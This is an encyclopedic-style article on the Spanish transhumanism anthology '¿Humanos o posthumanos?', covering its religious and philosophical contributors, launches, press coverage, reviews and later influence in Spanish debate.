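Her main argument applies to immortality but hardly to a longer life, because someone who expected to live to 200 would still know that death was coming. Transhumanists also have an answer on well-being, which Cortina reports fairly in his lecture. They concede that centuries of unchanged human life would be profoundly boring, but they expect the technologies that keep people healthy to expand their intelligence and experience as well. That reply depends on a second enhancement to make the first one bearable. It also partly supports Camps, since it implies that a very long life would suit only people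 who had become quite different from us.

The contribution by Soler, the abbot, partly corrects Camps. He wrote that trying to overcome our limits is also essential to being human and lasts from the first minute of life to the last breath. He objected only to the hope of taking God's place. Melloni warned that lasting a long time is not the same as being immortal, but allowed that technology could be an instrument in the passage from matter to spirit.

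Several religious contributors were stricter. The priest Jaime de Cendra held that technology, which belongs to this world, cannot achieve transcendence, and that only love can. Abdhafiz García Mora, a Sufi, wrote that we can either expect happiness from inventions or awaken to our divine reality. That choice is too stark, since a person can use a hearing aid and also pray. Mallarach went furthest, claiming that transhumanism can appeal only to people who believe in a dogma of materialist progress.

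Some religious people are transhumanists, so religious affiliation does not determine a person's view of transhumanism. Sequeiros (2016) observes in *El transhumanismo cuestiona las tesis tradicionales de nuestra cultura* that many believers consider religion and transhumanism compatible. They see improving the human condition as a use of the Creator's gifts that implies no criticism of his work. Buddhists also differed. Thubten Wangchen, a Tibetan monk, wrote in the debate that a person's value lies in the capacity for compassion and not in physical or mental excellence, while Cortina, in his lecture, counts the Dalai Lama among the promoters of Itskov's project.

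Wangchen's criterion could even favour some enhancements. Sequeiros summarises an *El País* article on the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, according to which people with extended abilities might become more ethical, less self-interested and more aware of others' needs. Braidotti prefers gradual change to the implants she associates with Nick Bostrom. Wangchen would presumably answer that compassion comes from inner work, and he and a supporter of enhancement would then disagree about whether compassion produced by a device was genuine.

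### Thinking machines and the next species

The philosopher Jordi Pigem called artificial intelligence an oxymoron. He wrote that machines only calculate rather than think, and that true intelligence is natural. He connected this with his belief that people in modern culture take lifeless mechanisms as their model because they think the universe itself is lifeless.

Science journalist Javier Sampedro, whose article Sequeiros reproduces at length, gives a good reply by citing a joke from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. Minsky defined intelligence as any kind of problem-solving we do not yet understand. Before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, everyone would have accepted victory over the world chess champion as proof of intelligence, and afterwards it no longer counted. Pigem never has to revise his definition in this way because it includes naturalness, but for the same reason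 it doesn't help predict what machines will be able to do.

Melloni was more open than Pigem to the possibility of conscious machines. He asked whether neurons, natural or artificial, create consciousness or only receive it, and whether artificial brains could become receptacles for it. If neurons create consciousness, artificial ones might too, and if they only receive it, other materials might as well. Ravasi was also more interested in the question than in an answer. He compared the brain's neurons to the stars of the Milky Way and argued that studying the brain raises problems about the soul, moral responsibility and the relation of mind to body, which bear on ethics and law as well as biology.

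Jordi Serra del Pino, a futures researcher, expected more from machines than any other contributor. Cortina took from him the idea that computer viruses might already be posthuman life. His second comment develops a proper argument over seven pages. Following a writer named Huston, he held that evolution favours systems that are better at handling complexity, processing information and organising themselves. He thought machines had already overtaken us in storing and transmitting information, and that our remaining advantage, in making unlikely connections and reasoning with vague concepts, was shrinking. Machines also tolerate cold and damage to the biosphere better than we do. He concluded that the posthuman, if it arrives, "will be the new dominant species on Earth".

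His remark about the shrinking advantage has held up well, but his inference from it to machine dominance is weaker. To show that machines organise themselves better, he points out that we could not function without computers, but in 2014 the dependence was mutual. His definition of artificial life also requires machines that reproduce, and a machine could be better at processing information without being able to do that.

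Serra del Pino does not quite defend this future, since he does not welcome it. Ellipse mentions "techno-optimist visions" among the contributions, but none of the 25 contributors in Cortina's two selections, and nobody in the first nine comments, argues that healthy people should enhance themselves. Plain advocacy comes from people outside the debate, such as Cordeiro and the philosopher David Pearce. Pearce told Fanjul that technology, wisely used, could bring superintelligence, very long lives and "superhappiness".

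The most promising place to look for a middle position is *¿Es posible un transhumanismo humanista?* ("Is a humanist transhumanism possible?"), a contribution of about two pages by the academics Corcó and Fernandez-Borsot (2015). Fernàndez Borsot later gave reasons for doubt in *Transhumanisme i alteritat*. He argues that transhumanists treat the world as a set of objects to manipulate, so that "improvement" comes to mean more power for the self and other people are overlooked. If he is right, a humanist version would have to start from relationships, as the philosopher Adela Cortina (2022) does in *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*. She holds that we become persons by recognising one another, and she still considers the new technologies valuable instruments for a better society.

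### Two readers' summaries

García Cuadrado and Ruiz each read the whole debate and listed its recurring points. He listed four and she listed nine, with considerable overlap.

| Theme | García Cuadrado | Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | The most repeated criticism: an enhanced elite would govern everyone else | The gap between rich and poor would widen, and abuses of power with it |
| Ethical control | Many ask for it, often in the name of human dignity | Urgent, and a matter for the whole of society as well as specialists |
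| Medicine | General agreement on using technology to cure | Prostheses and pacemakers help, but only with a team of people behind them |
| Nature | Contributors defend it without agreeing on what it is | People have lost touch with it and are using up its resources |
| Present needs | Poverty, hunger and injustice should come before an uncertain ideal | Absent from the nine points, but prominent in her conclusion |

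Ruiz asks who would decide how far to intervene, and on what premises, which García Cuadrado does not. This is harder to answer than whether there should be limits, and most of the contributors Cortina quotes do not raise it. Ruiz also says that freedom and dignity are what people stand most to lose. García Cuadrado adds the problem of enhancements that people have not chosen for themselves, and he connects inequality with democracy, since democratic constitutions assume that citizens have equal standing.

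García Cuadrado says inequality was the most repeated criticism, but neither reader gives counts. In the first nine comments, five writers appeal to spirit or to God and only three raise the division between rich and poor. If he is right, inequality must have become more prominent later.

Ruiz's statement that no contributor used catastrophist language is harder to accept. The fourth commenter, Andresh Coca, warned that "they" would try to confiscate readers' freedom. Mallarach, who wrote the last comment, predicted great suffering before the elites' attempt to dominate humanity failed against the laws of nature.

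## Reviews, press and later influence

### Two launches

More than 200 people came to the launch at La Pedrera in Barcelona on 23 March 2015. According to Muñoz, the journalist Ariadna Oltra moderated a debate between Victoria Camps, the engineer and former industry minister Joan Majó, the philosopher and theologian Francesc Torralba and the physicist Jorge Wagensberg. Màrius Carol spoke for the newspaper and Josep M. Mallarach for the contributors. Santi Vila, the Catalan minister for territory and sustainability, also spoke.

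At least three of the four panellists had written for the book, and two of them meant quite different things by posthumanism. In the extracts that Cortina published in 2020, Torralba accepts that economic thinking has too much power but wants people to respond by defending humanist principles, such as dignity and equity. Wagensberg feared that the "deceptive euphoria of collective identities" would lead to posthumanism if people failed to control it, and by posthumanism he meant a political failure that could happen without implants.

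The Madrid launch, on 30 June, was smaller in scope. The question in the programme, Fundación Tatiana Pérez de Guzmán el Bueno's *Transhumanismo* (2015), was whether transhumanism is an emerging ideology or science fiction. Cortina and Serra presented the book for half an hour, showed a ten-minute documentary and then held a public debate with Javier de Cendra, dean of IE Law School, and the geographer Emilio Chuvieco, who directed a chair of environmental ethics named after the foundation. Neither launch had a known transhumanist among the speakers, the same imbalance as in the original newspaper debate.

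### Newspapers and magazines

*La Vanguardia* interviewed Cortina the day after the Barcelona launch, but the newspaper was not neutral, since it had hosted the debate and its director had written the presentation. Publications with no stake in the book soon took an interest too.

Esther Peñas, who interviewed Cortina for *Ethic* in July 2015, began by saying that the theory reminded her of Hitler's plans to improve the species. Some readers were also uneasy. Emi Zugasti saw no point in living longer without being happier, and Sonia wrote that the interview had given her quite a fright. Modesto Usero, who left the longest comment, felt "betrayed" and proposed a "coherence coefficient" to measure how well people's feelings, thoughts and actions agree. He seems to have taken Cortina for a supporter of transhumanism, which is understandable because Cortina had just said that society should not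 slow this stage of evolution.

*El País* covered the book in October 2015 in a feature by Sergio Fanjul, which also appeared in its Brazilian edition. The Portuguese version, *O humano do futuro dá medo* ("The human of the future is frightening"; Fanjul, 2015), features the two coordinators alongside the transhumanists David Pearce and José Luis Cordeiro, who talk about the future rather than the book. Pearce defends "morphological freedom", each person's right to have whatever body they want. He expects many people to use it to match the beauty ideals of our ancestors on the African savannah, a less alien prospect than most of the book's contributors feared.

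El Mundo ran its interview in November under the headline "Technology will make us immortal", in quotation marks, although Cortina was explaining what transhumanists expect. The article also reports that Kurzweil promised the singularity by 2024, whereas his book *The Singularity Is Near* gives 2045. A reader who knew *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* only from this article could easily have thought that Cortina and Serra were promoting the ideas they had set out to criticise.

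In January 2016 Cortina and Serra set out their views in a two-page article for the Ideas supplement of El País. They complained that Spain had hardly debated transhumanism, and said it provided philosophical, moral and even spiritual cover for the technological side of the "postmodern neoliberal project". In a companion piece, Javier Sampedro also wrote that posthumanism was more naive about politics than about science. He hinted that the military had the most advanced artificial intelligence, which now looks like a poor guess, since private companies develop the leading systems.

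These pieces gave the book a national audience, but they are interviews, a feature and an article by the coordinators, and none assesses the book. This affects how much weight to give the figures that circulated with the 2021 reprint, for which Salmerón reports more than 150 press items, over a hundred related activities and about thirty videos, without listing them. Fragmenta keeps copies of many items on its website, including a few that mention the book only in passing, so the press total probably includes such mentions. Even so, probably few books of collected reader comments have received nearly as much attention.

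### The reviewers' verdicts

The fullest academic review is García Cuadrado's two-page piece in *Scripta Theologica*, the theology journal of the University of Navarra. He calls the book "experimental", halfway between popular science and the free debate of a democratic society, and recommends it more to readers interested in public opinion than to those interested in the current state of research. His reservation about research is fair, since the book gives specialists and amateurs equal standing. Recommending it as a guide to public opinion is generous, given his own warning about who took part.

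García Cuadrado's review is also harder on transhumanists than the evidence in the book allows. He argues that the questions in Part III show how shallow posthumanist proposals are, because nobody can understand the posthuman without first defining the human. But Cortina and Serra, who are both critics, wrote those questions, and asking them doesn't show that the other side has no answers. People who want to protect human nature also need to define it, and García Cuadrado finds the contributors' idea of nature "rather diffuse". He also says that the ideology has taken hold in a significant part of public opinion, although he has just reported that most of the participants leaned against it.

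Ruiz, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Valencia, was warmer. She found the book original because it moved a web discussion onto paper, and she valued the keywords and questions at the end. But she found it somewhat repetitive, because many contributors made the same points. The repetition is a fault for anyone reading the comments in order, but it is useful to researchers because it shows which arguments came to people most readily. A caption in her review is sharper than the text around it. It mocks transhumanists for saying "let's talk about posthumans" instead of confronting hunger, exploitation and corruption, a criticism that also applies in part to a 500-page book on the subject.

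Sequeiros, a geologist writing in the religion section of the online magazine *Tendencias21*, mostly reproduced the articles from *El País* and added questions of his own. He asked whether a person would still be human with 50 per cent of their biology replaced, or 80 per cent, and whether a device could induce religious belief. His article had 6,749 visits by March 2017. One reader, Pedro Rubal, replied that ethics could not regulate the change and that people would have to look for solutions afterwards. If he is right, Cortina and Serra's main hope, that society can agree on limits in advance, is unrealistic. The record is mixed. Countries banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had achieved it, but social media spread well before most governments had thought about regulating it.

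Izeta Comunicación's blog post *La ideología Transhumanista* (2016), written from San Sebastián and signed only "IZ", offered a political reading. Most of it repeats the coordinators' *El País* article almost word for word, so the blogger may not have read the book. The blogger mainly adds that the "neoliberal origin" of transhumanist proposals arouses immediate distrust. Cortina and Serra had written that transhumanism gives cover to a neoliberal project, which concerns whom it serves rather than where it came from. Neither version fits Nick Bostrom very well, since he supports progressive taxes and public subsidies for enhancement. The charge is more plausible against companies that would sell enhancements to whoever could pay.

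Xavier Vilella's review in Temes d'Avui (2017), a Catalan theology magazine published with ecclesiastical licence, describes the book's contents and offers almost no criticism. It appeared in an issue on artificial intelligence and transhumanism in which six of the eight main articles were by Cortina, Serra and people who had contributed to their book or their Santander course. Vilella also reviewed Cortina and Serra's two later collections in the same issue. Exaudi's undated English summary, *Exploring Transhumanism*, closely follows García Cuadrado's review and recommends the book, but omits his reservation about its scholarly value.

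Four of these six notices come from Catholic universities or publications, and a fifth from a section on religion. García Cuadrado and Ruiz both found faults in the book, but these writers had little reason to challenge Cortina's appeal to natural law or his belief that human life aspires to the transcendent. No known review is by a transhumanist or a secular philosopher, so nobody seems to have asked the coordinators in print why a reader without religious belief should accept their limits.

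### From Santander to "advanced humanism"

Cortina and Serra soon brought the subject to specialists in a course they directed at the Menéndez Pelayo International University (UIMP) in Santander from 2 to 4 September 2015. The foundation behind the Madrid launch sponsored it. The official programme, UIMP's *Singularidad Tecnológica, Mejoramiento Humano y Neuroeducación* (2015), gives one day each to the singularity, human enhancement and neuroeducation, which applies brain research to teaching. Neuroeducation was a sensible addition because it offers a way to raise people's abilities that even a strict critic of implants could accept.

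The course was also somewhat better balanced than the launches. On the first day, Ramón López de Mántaras and Torralba debated with the techno-optimist Eduardo Fernández. The second day had no comparable techno-optimist. Its speakers included Nicolás Jouve, a geneticist on Spain's national bioethics committee, who traced enhancement back to eugenics, and Elena Postigo, who spoke on human nature.

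The lectures became the book *Humanidad Infinita* (printed on its pages as *Humanidad ∞*) in 2016. It leaves out the talk on synthetic life by Ricard Solé, who had also written in the online debate, and adds a chapter by Fabricio Ballarini, a biologist at Argentina's national research council. The prologue to Cortina and Serra's collection, by the university's rector, César Nombela, is more combative than anything the two editors wrote. He says there is no room for neutral positions, and borrows an argument from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas about the "genetically programmed person". The argument is that people can change their opinions but not their genes, so those whose genes someone else selected might see much of their lives as the result of that person's decision.

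This objection is more precise than Serra's fear for the species, because it identifies someone who is wronged. The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and that parents already shape children through upbringing in ways they cannot undo. The first part of that reply does not answer Habermas's point, because a designer, unlike chance, has intentions. His point is weaker when almost any child would later welcome the change, such as resistance to a disease. Nombela allows for such cases by accepting genetic modification for health. He also doubts that a deeper redesign of human faculties is possible. If he is right, much of the moral argument is unnecessary.

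The second collection of 2016, *Singulares*, is about the ethics of emerging technologies for people with disabilities, a concern already visible in the donation of the royalties to SOM. That September Cortina returned to Santander for a course on ageing, where he reused the title *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* for a talk on enabling and inclusive societies.

Cortina's own book, *Humanismo avanzado para una sociedad biotecnológica*, followed in 2017. Díez Bosch (2017) summarises it in *Humanismo avanzado, la propuesta para contrarrestar el posthumanismo*, written for the Catholic news site Aleteia. Cortina expects humans, mutants, cyborgs and robots with legal personality to live side by side soon, and wants to prepare people for this with a universal ethics. He accepts enhancement within limits, quoting St Paul's principle that everything is permitted but not everything is good for us. According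 to the summary by Libreria Coletti, an Italian bookshop, this ethics comes from perennial wisdom, the religious traditions and humanist thought. Díez Bosch adds that Cortina is a Catholic and bases his advanced humanism on Christian humanism.

An ethics can have Christian roots and still be universal, as many defenders of human rights would say of their own, but it needs reasons that people of other beliefs can share. A transhumanist could also accept the principle that "not everything is good for us", and the disagreement starts over which enhancements are bad.

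Cortina's tone hardened over these years. He described himself as a techno-optimist in 2015 but was a "human-optimist" by 2017. In *Queda lejos el mundo feliz de la inmortalidad cibernética*, Constenla (2018) reports that he told a Galician newspaper that attempts to escape our natural condition have never turned out well. Hogar de la Madre's *Transhumanismo* (2018), a Catholic magazine interview, introduced him as working to preserve the human condition by confronting transhumanism. In a 2020 article, Cortina wrote that the movement's "globalist agenda" was advancing unstoppably. He does not say in the article who runs this agenda, and many people who use the technologies he lists, from robotics to nanotechnology, have never heard of transhumanism.

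National newspapers had sought him out in 2015, but several of the later interviews appeared in religious magazines. In one of these, *Un marco de referencia* in *Ciudad Nueva*, Gaudiano (2021) discussed transhumanism with him as an ideology that had been spreading through society for decades.

### Among Spanish writers on transhumanism

Postigo was working on transhumanism well before Cortina and Serra, who call her a pioneer of its study in Spain. Like them, she starts from human nature. The book's contribution was to bring the subject from specialists like her to newspaper readers. But the central figure in the academic debate that followed was Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga.

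Diéguez's *Transhumanismo* came out in Barcelona in 2017. At least three journals reviewed it the next year, including *Oxímora* (Gutierro Carrasco, 2018, *Transhumanismo. La búsqueda tecnológica del mejoramiento humano*). The University of Navarra's theology journal reviewed Cortina and Serra, while its philosophy journal, *Anuario Filosófico* (2018), reviewed Diéguez. The reviewer there notes that Diéguez examines the concept of a species, which Serra takes for granted when he warns about our disappearance. The reviewer in *Arbor* (2018) complains that critics of transhumanism often use insults and stale arguments to avoid a serious debate. *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* does not use insults, but most of its debate was among people who already agreed.

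Diéguez also supplies a secular objection that the book's reviewers did not make. In an interview with Telos (2025), he said that we cannot set permanent principles now, because we cannot know the moral ideals or aspirations of future generations. Cortina's "uncrossable" limits are meant to be such principles. A believer in natural law can reply that future people might simply be mistaken, as slave-owning societies were. That reply works for very general principles, such as respect for persons, but it is much weaker as a defence of a permanent ban on a particular technique, whose risks and uses may look quite different in a century.

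Adela Cortina, a moral philosopher in Valencia (not the book's co-editor Albert Cortina), offers another way to set limits. Her 2022 article in the journal *Pensamiento* builds a dialogic ethics on mutual recognition, in which a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it after a fair dialogue. A year of open comments from 213 people is much closer in spirit to her method than to natural law, which would be binding even if all 213 disagreed. Her approach has its own difficulty with germline changes, because the people most affected are not yet born and cannot take part.

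It is unclear how much scholars have used *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*. The only known review in an academic journal is García Cuadrado's, while Diéguez's first book on the subject has three. Reviews are a rough measure, and an anthology of comments is harder to cite than a single author's argument. A citation count would be better evidence, but none is available, and compiling one would mean separating two authors who both appear as "A. Cortina". The evidence so far suggests that the book mattered more to public discussion than to research, roughly as García Cuadrado predicted.

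In Latin America, too, there is more evidence that the book was distributed than that it was discussed. Salmerón says that some of the hundred activities took place there but does not name any, and the Mexican branch of the bookseller Herder has listed the book. There is clearer evidence of discussion for Diéguez's second book on the subject, *Cuerpos inadecuados* (2021). Quer (2022), writing from Chile, reviewed it for a Mexican philosophy journal in *Reseña de Cuerpos inadecuados*, and Moreno Sarmiento reviewed it for a Colombian one in *Cuerpos inadecuados. El desafío transhumanista a la filosofía*.

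No discussion of *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* firmly dated to 2024–2026 has come to light, though Exaudi's undated summary may be from those years. The subject is still actively discussed in Spain. Diéguez told Telos in November 2025 that researchers had already extended the lives of mice and rejuvenated them, that companies such as Altos Labs were spending billions on the problem, and that trials in people had so far produced modest results.
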